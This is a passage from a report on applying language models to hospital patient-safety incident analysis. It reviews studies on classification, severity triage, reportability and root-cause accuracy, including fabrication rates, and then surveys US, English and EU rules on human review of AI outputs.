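Krifors and colleagues also measured the model's consistency by having it classify each report six times, three from its initial instructions and three from a critical second look. They suggest sending a report to a person when the classifications split four to two or three to three. This can catch ambiguous reports, but it would miss an error the model repeats in all six classifications, such as misreading a catalogue as a drug.

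Stanford's pilot shows a similar drop, from 91% for broad categories to 83% for narrow ones. Wang and Wang also cite a study by Chen, Rogers and colleagues (2026) in which a language model classified 9,357 safety reports with high agreement. Because the study did not test live use, Wang and Wang treat it as evidence only that the method is ready to pilot.

Broad categories look accurate enough for routing reports and charting overall trends, if staff check samples. Narrow categories need more care because nearly one label in four is wrong. A hospital relying on them could train its nurses in giving drugs when most of the errors arose in prescribing. Random mistakes would partly cancel out in a chart, but a model that regularly confuses the same two stages would distort the trend.

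### Judging severity

Beidler, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared human and machine performance in *Automated Triaging and Transfer Learning of Incident Learning Safety Reports*. They trained two models on reports from one US radiation oncology department, which had collected 7,094. A weekly panel of staff had scored each report for severity. One model was a support vector machine, an older technique that here used the words in a report but ignored their order. The other was BlueBERT, a small language model trained on medical text.

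The researchers scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen high-severity report above a randomly chosen low-severity one. Random ranking would score 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. On the department's own reports, the support vector machine scored 0.82 and BlueBERT 0.81.

For the human comparison, the researchers used 59 reports that colleagues had edited for clarity. Twenty-six employees had given these reports 709 ratings in an earlier study. Against the panel's consensus, the employees scored 0.81, the support vector machine 0.85, and two versions of BlueBERT 0.76 and 0.74.

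"As good as humans" is a modest claim here, because staff in that department agreed with one another only fairly well, at 0.376 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models were about as good as individual employees at predicting what a panel would decide, and they had the advantage of training on thousands of the panel's past scores. Some disagreement also arises because reports leave out necessary details. For example, one reporter wrote that staff had used the wrong headrest for one session of a patient's radiotherapy. Neither a person nor a model can determine the severity without knowing which part of the body staff were treating and how many sessions were planned.

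The models did badly on reports from a second, international collection run by the International Atomic Energy Agency. BlueBERT fell to 0.56 and the support vector machine to 0.42, which is worse than chance. The two collections used different severity scales, which may explain part of the drop. BlueBERT recovered to 0.78 after further training on a few hundred of the international reports.

Even the retrained model missed many high-severity reports when it flagged only a few reports. The international test set contained 39 high-severity reports and 76 others. When the model flagged the top 20%, it found 18 of the 39 and raised five false alarms. When it flagged half, it found 31 and raised 27 false alarms. A reviewer who read the flagged half and closed the rest would have missed eight high-severity reports.

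A ranking like this helps people decide which reports to read first, but it does not justify closing the lowest-ranked reports unread. A hospital also has no reason to trust a severity model trained elsewhere until it has tested the model on its own reports.

### Deciding whether an event is reportable

Triage can also mean deciding whether the law requires a hospital to report an event. *PSEBench* (Han, Young and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 general-purpose and medical language models on this task, using Minnesota's list of 29 reportable adverse health events. Several of the models are much newer than those in the other studies.

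The researchers built 5,074 artificial cases. They first broke each legal provision into the conditions that make an event reportable or exempt. A language model drafted these conditions, and people checked them. Another model then wrote a case to fit the conditions, taking its setting from a real Japanese incident report. Automated checks rejected cases whose facts did not match the intended answer.

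In most cases the account was complete. In 1,362 cases, a decisive fact was missing and the model could request it from a simulated patient record. In another 257, the facts were complete but the law was contradictory or did not cover the situation, so the correct response was to pass the case to a person. The table shows how often five of the models gave the correct verdict.

| Model | Complete cases | Missing facts | Unclear law | Unclear law, but called reportable |
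|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.6% | 92.4% | 65.4% | 23.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.8% | 91.9% | 66.5% | 32.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.8% | 89.9% | 56.8% | 40.1% |
| GPT-5 | 97.0% | 88.7% | 7.8% | 72.4% |
| MedGemma (27B) | 60.3% | 38.0% | 0.0% | 98.4% |

The leading models were rarely wrong when the account was complete, and they usually requested more information when a fact was missing. In cases with missing facts, Gemini 3.1 Pro made no request 9.4% of the time, GPT-5.5 16%, and MedGemma, a Google model specialised for medicine, 99.7%. All three medical models in the test did poorly, so a hospital should not assume that a medical model will perform better on safety work.

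When the law was unclear, most models tended to call the event reportable. This is the safer mistake if a person then checks each case, but it lengthens the review queue. Models also often reached the right verdict but gave incomplete legal grounds for it. The best model scored 74% for citing the correct legal basis, on a measure that combines precision and recall.

No people took the same test, so these scores can't be compared with a human score. Two patient safety experts reviewed 90 of the cases and agreed with the intended answer in 28 of 30 complete cases, 29 of 30 with missing facts and all 30 with unclear law. Because they disputed two of the complete cases, it is hard to tell whether the remaining 2% in a score of 98% reflects the model's mistakes or faults in the answer key.

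Real incident reports are also messier than the test cases. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their cases lack some of the disorder and unusual abbreviations of hospital notes, and that a live record system would be harder to search than their simulated one. The automated checks made the test easier still by removing narratives that did not clearly express the intended facts, a screening step that a ward's incident reports do not go through.

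On this evidence, a strong model can apply a written reporting rule to a clear and complete account. It would work well as a second check for reportable events that staff have overlooked. It is much worse at recognising when the rule gives no answer, and even the best models in the test got about a third of those cases wrong.

### Finding events in medical records

Trujillo and colleagues report conflicting accuracy figures for a tool that detects epinephrine errors in children's ambulance charts, so the headline figures should be treated with caution. Their abstract gives 97.9% for overdoses and 91.6% for delays in treatment, but their results section gives 85% and 94%. The abstract's figures are close to those in an earlier version of the paper, posted in December 2025, where the tool was right about overdoses in 293 of 300 charts (97.7%) and about delays in 274 (91.3%).

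| Overdose detection | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 version | 89% (31 of 35 alarms) | 91% (31 of 34 overdoses) |
| September 2026 version | 85% | 79% |

The two versions probably counted different things. In the earlier one, 34 of the 300 charts (11%) contained an overdose, so a tool that flagged nothing would have been 89% accurate. The later figures for accuracy, precision and recall are consistent with each other only if about 44% of the charts contained one. The later version may have included milder overdoses, of at least twice the recommended dose, as well as the tenfold ones. Until the researchers clarify this, it is safest to assume the tool misses between one in eleven and one in five overdoses.

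In the later version, a plain language model that made the whole decision itself, instead of leaving it to the tool's fixed rules, found 90% of overdoses, compared with 79% for the tool, but more of its alarms were false. The researchers prefer their tool because it better balances finding overdoses against avoiding false alarms. A hospital that worries most about missed events and has staff to check alarms might reasonably choose the plain model.

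Most of the tool's own errors occurred when it extracted facts. It failed to extract a usable value in 22 charts, and in six it invented a dose or added doses up wrongly. It misapplied the rules in another six. The doctors who supplied the answer key disagreed on 28 charts before they settled on a joint answer. They tended to treat contradictory entries as mistakes in the record, while the tool took every entry literally.

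The tool reviewed a two-page chart in less than a minute, while expert reviewers needed more than ten. Most charts would otherwise get no safety review, so even though the tool misses a fifth of overdoses, it can still find many that nobody would have reported. The results support using it to screen for errors that a hospital can define by a dose or a time, with a person checking each alarm, but not treating an unflagged chart as free of error. They also do not cover harms that are hard to define by a rule, such as a late diagnosis.

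### Proposing causes

Wang and colleagues ran the most complete test of how well AI models analyse the causes of incidents, using 19 published radiotherapy incidents. The answer key was a national expert panel's analysis of each incident. Five medical physicists scored the models' analyses, two for each case, without knowing which model had written which.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Causes physicists judged correct | Analyses with invented or inaccurate details | Overall rating (out of 5) |
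|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 80% | 92% | 11% | 4.82 |
| GPT-4o | 70% | 75% | 88% | 32% | 4.26 |
| Grok 3 | 61% | 72% | 82% | 29% | 4.26 |
| o3 | 66% | 69% | 77% | 61% | 3.76 |

Precision here is the share of a model's proposed causes that matched something in the experts' analysis. Recall is meant to be the share of the experts' causes that the model found. But the researchers counted the model's matching causes, and two of these could match the same expert cause, so the recall figures may be somewhat too high.

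The fabrications were usually minor, such as an explanatory detail the narrative did not support, and they rarely changed the proposed remedy. But the researchers did not grade their severity, and they want qualified staff to verify every cause and action. They consider even the best model's 11% tolerable only if human review is mandatory.

The physicists' ratings were generous, but they varied from one physicist to another. Two physicists gave the same overall rating only 43% of the time, although they were within one point 76% of the time. They agreed 79% of the time on whether an analysis contained invented information. With 19 incidents and this much variation, small differences between models mean little.

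The researchers also used software to measure how similar in meaning each model's text was to the experts' text. The four models scored between 0.79 and 0.83 overall, with no statistically significant difference, yet one of them invented or misstated details more than five times as often as another. An automatic score alone would have hidden this difference, which was the most important one. A fluent analysis on the right subject can score well for similarity while containing a false detail, so hospitals should be wary of vendors who offer similarity as proof of accuracy.

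The study's main weakness is that its narratives came from cases that experts had already analysed and published for teaching. Someone writing such a narrative may choose details that point to the known cause, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the ones they used may contain implicit clues. The published analyses may also have been in the models' training data. The researchers tried two unpublished incidents from their own hospital and found the results satisfactory, but they had no expert analysis of those incidents for comparison.

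The same problem affects a study at NYU Langone, a New York health system. In *Utilization of GPT for Enhanced Safety and Quality Review in Healthcare*, Kim, Harnick and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4 summaries of 11 root cause analysis cases in which delivery was delayed after worrying but inconclusive recordings of the baby's heart rate. Prompting the model and reviewing its answers took about 30 minutes, while manual review took more than eight hours. GPT-4 found seven themes and correctly identified one case that did not belong in the set. The paper reports "similarities" with the manual review but no measure of agreement. People had already selected and investigated the cases, so GPT-4 saved time only in looking for patterns across them.

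A larger study shows the risk of running statistics on causes assigned by a model. In *Quantitative Risk Assessment in Radiation Oncology via LLM-Powered Root Cause Analysis*, Wang, Najad-Davarani and colleagues (2025) had a language model assign a treatment step and contributing factors to each of 254 incidents at their institution. They analysed the results statistically and concluded that the method is more objective than traditional approaches. Their abstract reports no check of the model's labels against human ones. They found a strong link between treatment planning and "procedural" factors, covering 152 incidents, but the same model had assigned both labels. A model that calls most problems procedural would produce that link whatever had happened in the clinic. The treatment steps also did little to explain which incidents were severe, with a pseudo R² (a rough measure of explanatory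 power, where 0 means none) of 0.033.

A more convincing test, which none of these studies ran, would give a model the first report exactly as staff filed it, before any investigation. Researchers would then compare its proposed causes with what the investigation later established, including causes that the evidence ruled out. Experienced investigators would work from the same report to show how well people do with such limited information. In the morphine case, for example, the test would show whether the model's output or the investigators' included a question about a second type of pump.

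For now, the results support using a model to look for themes across investigations that people have completed, and to suggest causes for an investigation team to examine. They do not show how often a model identifies the true cause of a new event.

### What newer models may change

Developers have since replaced all the commercial language models in these studies. The tests of causal analysis are the most dated, since they used models from 2025 or earlier. The Swiss results come from a model small enough to run on a laptop, and Wang and colleagues mention its successor, Gemma 4, as an option for hospitals that want to keep reports on their own computers. Today's best models would probably misread reports and invent information less often, but they cannot settle cases in which experts disagree about the right answer.

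The reportability test gives the clearest evidence of progress because it includes two generations of the same model family. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, accuracy rose only from 97.0% to 97.8% on complete cases, but from 7.8% to 66.5% on cases where the law was unclear. A hospital that compared the two models only on straightforward reports would have seen almost no difference.

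## Where law and accreditation require a human

None of the main rules on incident investigation in the United States, England or the European Union expressly requires a person to review an AI-drafted analysis. Investigation rules generally have no provision on AI, and AI rules mostly concern treatment, insurance or employment. Human review is still hard to avoid, because some of these rules reserve a judgement for a clinician and others hold a governing body accountable for the result.

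A rule's force depends on its source. A regulator or court can enforce a law against anyone it covers. An accreditation condition binds only organisations that want to keep their accreditation. Guidance binds nobody directly, but a court may consult it when deciding whether a hospital took reasonable care.

### An express rule, for insurers

California law expressly requires a human to make a different kind of decision, whether a treatment is medically necessary. Senate Bill 1120, in force since 1 January 2025, applies to these reviews by health plans and disability insurers. AI and other software may not deny, delay or change care on the ground of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may make the determination, and they must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and individual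 circumstances.

The statute therefore specifies which decision needs a human, who that human must be and what evidence they must consider. But it allows software to approve a request without a doctor, and it sets no minimum time for a review.

That rule does not apply to a hospital's analysis of its own incidents. A comparable rule for patient safety might forbid a hospital to close or downgrade an incident based on an AI output alone, and require a trained investigator to read the original report first. Hospitals have to derive a similar requirement from rules written without AI in mind.

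### The Joint Commission's policy

Accreditation by the Joint Commission is voluntary, but an accredited hospital that wilfully fails to respond to a sentinel event can put its accreditation at risk. Under the Joint Commission's policy, the hospital must complete an analysis and a corrective action plan within 45 business days of any sentinel event, or of learning about it, whether or not it reports the event. The deadline is the same in the policy's hospital, home care and nursing care editions.

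The policy has no provision on AI, but its credibility tests require people close to the work to take part, and a senior leader should help approve the actions. A hospital could let a language model write every sentence and still comply, but only if those people took part and somebody validated the facts. The policy does not require the hospital to name a reviewer of record or mark which passages came from AI.

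Some of the smaller requirements also bear on AI drafts:

- The analysis should include a bibliography of recent evidence. Language models sometimes invent references, so somebody has to open each one.
- The documents a hospital submits should not name the staff or patients involved. A draft built from raw incident reports may well contain names.
- The action plan must include at least one action of intermediate or greater strength. The AI draft in the morphine case proposed only retraining and a second person's check, both weaker actions, so it would fail on this point even if its account of the cause were right.

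Outside scrutiny depends heavily on whether the hospital reports the event. If it does, a patient safety specialist at the Joint Commission reviews the analysis. The hospital gets another 15 business days to correct an unacceptable analysis, and its accreditation may suffer if the second version is also unacceptable. But reporting is voluntary, and the surveyors who visit hospitals are told not to search for sentinel events. They check that the hospital has a process and may cite it for a missing analysis, but they do not judge whether an analysis is credible. If the hospital doesn't report an event, it could therefore keep a perfunctory AI-written analysis that no Joint Commission specialist has assessed.

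### The new event list in January 2027

In a March webinar, the Joint Commission (2026) said it will change its list of events that trigger these duties from January 2027. It will adopt the National Quality Forum's 28 serious reportable events and keep three of its own about violence against staff, for a total of 31. Thirteen of the 28 are already on its list, and the other 15 are not listed by name but already meet the current definition. The duties to investigate and improve will stay the same, and reporting will remain voluntary.

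The definition of a sentinel event will also change: the event will have to be clearly tied to a patient's encounter with a health care organisation, serious, and largely preventable. The Joint Commission wants reviewers to follow five steps, which are to read the event's name, read its intended scope and definitions, check that it arose from the patient's care, establish how badly the patient was harmed, and judge whether better care could largely have prevented it. A language model can draft answers to all five, but the last two often need facts missing from the first report, such as how long the morphine patient needed intensive care or whether anyone could have loaded dose limits onto the borrowed pumps.

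Nine of the 28 events count whatever the outcome, even if they are near misses. The Joint Commission's example is someone bringing a metal object into the innermost zone of an MRI unit, where the magnet could pull it towards a patient. A triage tool that ranks reports by harm would put such an event near the bottom if nobody was hurt. Hospitals that use severity rankings should therefore check before January that these nine events reach a person by another route. Models trained on past triage decisions will need particular attention, because those decisions followed the old list.

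Under the current policy, when a hospital is unsure whether an event is a sentinel event, it must presume that the event needs a comprehensive analysis. An "uncertain" label from an AI tool therefore does not justify closing a case.

### Medicare's quality programme condition

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. Hospitals that treat Medicare patients must by law meet CMS's conditions of participation. One of these, 42 CFR 482.21, dates from CMS's *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Hospital Conditions of Participation* (2003). It requires hospitals to track medical errors and adverse events, analyse their causes, take preventive action and share the lessons throughout the hospital. eCFR's *Condition of participation* sets out a parallel quality programme rule for critical access hospitals, which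 are small and mostly rural.

The regulation holds the governing body, the medical staff and administrative officials responsible and accountable for the programme. This duty is now in paragraph (f), according to the text that CustomsMobile reproduces, though older commentary places it in paragraph (e). The regulation has no rule on AI and does not require a person to read every report. CMS lets each hospital choose its reporting mechanism, so a hospital may use AI to sort reports, but its leaders remain accountable for anything the sorting misses.

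CMS's *Revision to State Operations Manual (SOM), Hospital Appendix A* (2023) explains to inspectors how to apply the rule. It is official guidance, not law, but it shows what a hospital will have to produce. Inspectors pick at least three adverse events or errors and ask for written evidence that the hospital used a systemic approach to find the cause, made changes, and checked whether they worked. They also interview staff. A language model can easily write the analysis, but staff who were never asked about the event could reveal in an interview that no investigation took place.

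The governing body must also specify how often the hospital collects safety data and in what detail. CMS does not expect board members to be technical experts, but they need enough information to know what they are approving. A board that approved an AI ranking of reports without learning that staff read only the top 200 would arguably lack that information. The board must also ensure that contractors' work lets the hospital meet its obligations. CMS does not discuss software suppliers, but a hospital would struggle to argue that it was not responsible for a vendor's tool.

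CMS gives the example of a hospital whose own records show three operations at the wrong site and five near misses within a year, with no analysis or change afterwards. That hospital would be breaking the rule. It would still be in breach if an AI tool had sorted the eight reports under different themes, though the tool's error might explain the failure.

When CMS issued the guidance, this condition ranked third of the 24 for deficiencies cited by inspectors. But hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission generally count as meeting Medicare's conditions, so government inspectors visit them mainly after complaints or for sample checks.

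### State reporting laws

States add their own duties, which vary widely. 24x7 Magazine reports that states and organisations often implement the National Quality Forum's list differently, so a tool configured for one state may apply the wrong test in another.

Minnesota requires a hospital to report a listed event within 15 working days of discovering it. The hospital must conduct a root cause analysis that considers staffing levels, and send the state its findings and corrective action plan within 60 days. In the morphine case, an AI draft that did not consider the nurse's absent colleague would not meet the staffing requirement, even though the investigation later found that factor to be weak.

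Pennsylvania's 2002 law on medical errors, the MCARE Act, requires each hospital to have a patient safety officer, who is responsible for ensuring that someone investigates every report of a serious event or incident. The hospital must report a serious event within 24 hours of confirming it and give the patient a written disclosure within seven days. The Act doesn't stop the officer from using AI to organise the work. But if the hospital leaves reports unread because AI ranked them low, the officer will struggle to show that those reports were investigated.

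Neither law has a provision on AI. Their short deadlines make a tool that spots reportable events attractive but also make its mistakes more serious, because a hospital may miss a deadline before anyone audits the tool.

### Device rules

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some AI tools, and requires hospitals to report harm involving devices.

Under 21 CFR Part 803, a hospital must report a death or serious injury within ten working days of receiving information that reasonably suggests a device caused or contributed to it. The hospital reports deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. User error counts as a possible contribution, so the morphine overdose was probably reportable even though the borrowed pump worked as designed. If an AI tool filed the case under "staff error", the people who make device reports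 might not see it.

A hospital does not have to report an incident if it has information that would lead a person qualified to make a medical judgement to reasonably conclude that the device played no part. The regulation lists physicians, nurses, risk managers and biomedical engineers as examples of qualified people. The hospital must also keep the information that the qualified person used. This regulation comes closer than most US rules to requiring human review of an incident classification. An AI output can inform the decision not to report, but the hospital needs a qualified person to make it.

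Whether an AI safety tool is a medical device depends on its intended use. US device law covers products for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease and excludes software for a health facility's administrative support. A tool that groups last quarter's reports or drafts a root cause analysis will normally fall outside the device rules. A tool that reads live records and warns that a particular patient is receiving too much morphine may be a device unless it meets the conditions for exempt decision support, one of which is that the clinician can independently review the basis for its advice. Using the same detection software during treatment, rather than to screen old charts, could therefore bring it under the device rules.

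Policy on newer tools is still developing. In October, the American Hospital Association sent the FDA recommendations on possible regulatory frameworks for medical devices that use generative AI (AHA News, *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices*, 2026). These recommendations concern medical devices, so they would not by themselves bring retrospective incident analysis under FDA oversight.

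### Confidentiality and AI vendors

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 affects which tools a hospital can safely use and who may see the results, although it does not require human review. The Act protects "patient safety work product", which includes analyses that a hospital prepares for a patient safety organisation within a designated confidential system. Courts generally cannot compel disclosure of this material or admit it as evidence. Medical records and other original records are not protected, even if the hospital sends copies to the patient safety organisation.

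A hospital may share protected material with a contractor that carries out patient safety work on its behalf. An AI vendor can be such a contractor, but the contract should describe the work and must not let the vendor pass the material on. A vendor that used the material to train a product for other customers would be hard to describe as working on the hospital's behalf. Pasting a report into a public chatbot is riskier because the hospital has no such contract with the chatbot's operator. Under the federal rules, material stays privileged even after an improper disclosure, so one mistake should not give litigants access to it. But the hospital can face civil penalties for knowing or reckless disclosure, and privileges under state law may be easier to lose.

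Some material never qualifies for protection. Federal guidance from 2016 excludes records that a hospital creates to satisfy an outside obligation, such as a state reporting law. In 2017 the Florida Supreme Court refused protection to incident records that state law required. If a hospital runs an AI tool outside its confidential system, a lawsuit might force it to hand over a rejected draft that blames a nurse.

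Confidentiality can also conflict with inspection. If a hospital withholds an analysis as privileged, CMS tells inspectors to ask for other evidence of compliance and to cite a deficiency if the hospital cannot provide enough. A hospital that keeps AI drafts and reviewers' comments in the protected system therefore also needs unprotected evidence that it analysed the event and acted.

Patient privacy law applies separately. In *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* (2025), Joint Commission and CHAI remind hospitals that a vendor handling identifiable patient data may need a business associate agreement under US privacy rules and should receive only the minimum data necessary.

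### Federal hospitals

Federally run hospitals, such as those of the VA, have an additional rule that does address AI. The White House Office of Management and Budget issued Memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025, and it binds federal agencies but not private hospitals.

The memorandum's strictest requirements cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such AI before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight and accountability. They had a year, until April 2026, to put these practices in place, and must stop using any high-impact tool that does not comply unless they grant a waiver.

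AI used for incident analysis is not obviously high-impact. A tool that drafts headings for an investigation team probably falls outside the definition. One that decides by itself which overdoses to investigate is more likely to qualify, since a wrong decision could leave a dangerous pump in use. So is a tool whose output is the main basis for disciplining a nurse. Even for high-impact AI, the memorandum leaves agencies to choose oversight that suits the use, so it does not always require a human to approve each output.

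### Voluntary AI guidance and certification

The most relevant US guidance on AI comes from the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group whose members include health systems, patient groups and technology companies. Their 2025 guidance covers tools for "care quality management" as well as diagnosis and treatment, so it extends to incident analysis. It advises hospitals to keep the board informed, train users, monitor each tool after introducing it and appoint someone with technical expertise to lead AI use, but it does not recommend that a person review every output.

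Joint Commission and CHAI suggest matching monitoring to risk, with frequent checks for tools that inform clinical decisions and periodic checks for those that help with administration or documentation. A triage tool for incident reports could easily end up in the second group because it doesn't directly affect a patient's treatment. But it influences which hazards the hospital investigates, so an error may leave future patients exposed. Joint Commission and CHAI also tell hospitals to ask what could go wrong if a tool performs badly, which is a better basis for deciding how often to check it.

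It also advises treating any harm or near miss that AI contributed to as a patient safety event. If a tool graded a severe overdose as minor and nobody investigated it as a result, the misgrading could reasonably have its own incident report.

CHAI (2026) released more detailed governance playbooks on 27 May 2026, covering eight areas that include risk assessment, third-party management and training. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* reports that the Joint Commission opened a certification programme building on them the next week. The programme does not validate individual products, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. A certificate is therefore evidence about an organisation's governance, but it does not prove that a particular triage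 tool works or that staff review its outputs well. Hughes (2026), in *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification*, reported in August that Hackensack Meridian Health was the first health system to be certified.

Voluntary guidance can still acquire legal weight. The law firm Baker Donelson describes human-in-the-loop review as a governance baseline for AI that affects patients, and calls the partnership between CHAI and the Joint Commission a "new standard of care". If courts agreed, a hospital that ignored the guidance could find it harder to defend a negligence claim. For now this is a law firm's advice to clients, and it mainly concerns AI that affects patients directly.

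### England

NHS England published the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework in 2022 to replace the Serious Incident Framework. The NHS Standard Contract, not statute, requires NHS trusts and independent organisations that provide NHS-funded hospital care to follow it.

Each organisation must have a policy and a plan for responding to incidents, involve the patients, families and staff affected, and use methods that examine the whole system. National rules require a full investigation of some events, including deaths that were more likely than not due to problems in care. For many others, the organisation chooses a proportionate response under its plan. The framework does not regulate AI drafts and would allow a trust to use one as preparation, but having software analyse the report would not meet the duty to involve a family if nobody spoke to them.

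The statutory duty of candour is more specific about who must judge harm. Regulation 20 of the Health and Social Care Act 2008 (Regulated Activities) Regulations 2014 binds providers registered with the Care Quality Commission, England's health and care regulator. It has applied to NHS bodies since November 2014 and to other providers since April 2015. Whether an incident triggers the duty depends on the harm it caused or, for NHS bodies, could cause, "in the reasonable opinion of a health care professional". An AI harm grade is not such an opinion, so a trust that relied on a "low harm" grade without a professional considering the incident would have skipped the judgement the legal test requires.

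Once the duty applies, the provider must tell the patient, or someone acting for them, as soon as reasonably practicable. At least one representative of the provider must do this in person, give a true account of the facts known at the time, explain what further enquiries are appropriate and apologise. A written notification follows. Software can help draft the letter but cannot replace the conversation, and whoever leads that conversation needs to know which statements in the draft a person has verified. Failure to notify a patient properly can be a criminal offence.

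England also has two clinical safety standards for health IT, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for organisations that use the products. Both have statutory backing under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. They require a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician with suitable training, to oversee a system's safety assessment and approve its safety case. The officer does not have to review each output. The standards mainly cover software that influences care as it happens, such as a live overdose detector. A tool that sorts old incident reports will often be outside their scope.

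Reform may change this. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, which regulates medical devices in the UK, set up a National Commission in September 2025 to advise on regulating AI in health care. Its September 2026 recommendations create no duty for hospitals until the government or a regulator puts them into legislation, a standard or a contract.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has the most explicit legal rules on human oversight, but they apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include systems for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices that need outside assessment. Annex III lists systems for triaging emergency patients but not incident analysis. Hospitals also call the sorting of incident reports "triage", but it is a different activity.

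For high-risk systems, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider, usually the developer, to design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer, such as a hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The hospital must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell workers and their representatives before using the system in the workplace. Neither article requires a person to approve every output, so live monitoring may be enough if the overseer can step in effectively.

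These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, an amending package that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Hospitals should check the consolidated text of the Act before planning around either date.

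Annex III of the EU AI Act lists as high-risk any AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance or behaviour, or to make decisions about promotion or dismissal. A safety tool that counts pump errors by nurse and gives managers a ranking fits this description, but one that groups the errors by ward does not. The Act exempts some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not those that profile people, and profiling includes automated assessment of a person's performance at work.

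A tool that drafts "Nurse A misprogrammed the pump" for a learning review is a harder case. Its supplier could argue that its purpose is to understand an event, not to evaluate Nurse A. That argument is reasonable if managers do not use the output in appraisals and the tool does not compile a history of each nurse. It becomes weak once managers search the drafts by name before deciding on a promotion. A hospital that repurposes a tool this way can take on the duties of a provider. Removing names before analysis avoids much of the problem and usually hinders an investigation little, because investigators can keep the names separately for interviews.

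The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018, regardless of whether a system is high-risk. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Suspending a nurse because an AI tool's output attributed an overdose to her would clearly be such a decision if nobody examined the case first. Exceptions exist, including for explicit consent, but they generally come with safeguards such as a right to human intervention.

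A manager's signature may not be enough to avoid Article 22. In the *SCHUFA* case in 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score could itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. By analogy, a hospital that routinely relied heavily on an AI blame score to discipline staff could fall under the article even if a manager formally made the decision. Judging by the leading cases, no court has applied that reasoning to incident analysis, and a draft that an investigation team tests against other evidence is much less likely to be covered. The UK has replaced its version of Article 22 with new provisions under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which depend on whether a person had "meaningful" involvement in the decision.

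### Binding duties at a glance

The table leaves out voluntary guidance and California's rule for insurers. "None" in the last column means the rule has no specific provision on AI.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What people must do | Force and status | AI provision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission Sentinel Event Policy | Accredited organisations | Analyse every sentinel event and plan action within 45 business days, with people close to the work taking part | Accreditation condition; new event list in January 2027 | None |
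| 42 CFR 482.21 | Hospitals in Medicare | Analyse causes and act; governing body, medical staff and officials are accountable | Federal law, in force | None |
| Minnesota adverse event law | Hospitals in the state | Report listed events within 15 working days; send findings and plan within 60 days | State law, in force | None |
| Pennsylvania MCARE Act | Hospitals in the state | Patient safety officer ensures investigation; hospital discloses serious events in writing within seven days | State law, in force | None |
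| 21 CFR Part 803 | Hospitals and other device users it covers | Report device-related deaths and serious injuries; a qualified person judges whether a device played no part | Federal law, in force | None |
| Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act | Holders of protected safety material | Keep it confidential and share it only as the rules permit | Federal law, in force | None |
| Memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies, including the VA | Provide suitable human oversight of high-impact AI | Executive directive; practices due by April 2026 | Yes |
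| Patient Safety Incident Response Framework | Providers under the NHS Standard Contract | Respond under a plan and involve those affected | Contractual duty, in force | None |
| Duty of candour, Regulation 20 | Registered providers in England | A health care professional judges harm; a representative tells the patient in person | Law, in force | None |
| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Makers and users of health IT within scope | Clinical safety officer approves the safety assessment | Standards with statutory backing, in force | None |
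| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI | Design for oversight; assign competent people with authority to oversee | EU law; December 2027 or August 2028 under the Digital Omnibus | Yes |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations that control personal data | Avoid solely automated decisions with significant effects, unless an exception applies | EU law, in force | Covers automated decisions generally |

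## Deciding which AI outputs must be reviewed before use

The law reserves a few judgements for a person, such as a professional's opinion on harm under England's duty of candour. For everything else, a hospital has to decide which AI outputs somebody must check before they take effect. A workable procedure, which is good practice and not a legal requirement, sorts them into three classes:

- Full review before any effect: a reviewer of record compares every output with its source and accepts, changes or rejects it.
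- Review of a sample: outputs take effect at once, and a person regularly checks some of them. The hospital decides in advance what error rate would move the output to full review.
- Routine monitoring: nobody checks individual outputs as a matter of course, but someone watches totals, corrections and complaints, and looks into any change.

Routine monitoring works better across tools than on each one alone. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that uses one language model for three kinds of summary. Each kind omits information too rarely for the problem to stand out. When staff pool the omissions, they find that the omissions happen when the input is too long, and one fix works for all three kinds. Kellogg and colleagues expect very high-risk uses to need human oversight as well.

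### Four tests

A hospital should classify each AI output by both what it is and how it will be used, because the same harm grade can be plotted on a quarterly chart or used to decide whether to investigate an incident. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) proposes basing the level of oversight on how much an output influences a decision and how serious the consequences are. Patient safety work needs two further tests, because its errors can go unnoticed and its outputs can blame people.

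1. What does the output trigger? Closing a report or sending a letter has more effect than suggesting where to look.
2. How severe would an error be, and could the hospital undo it?
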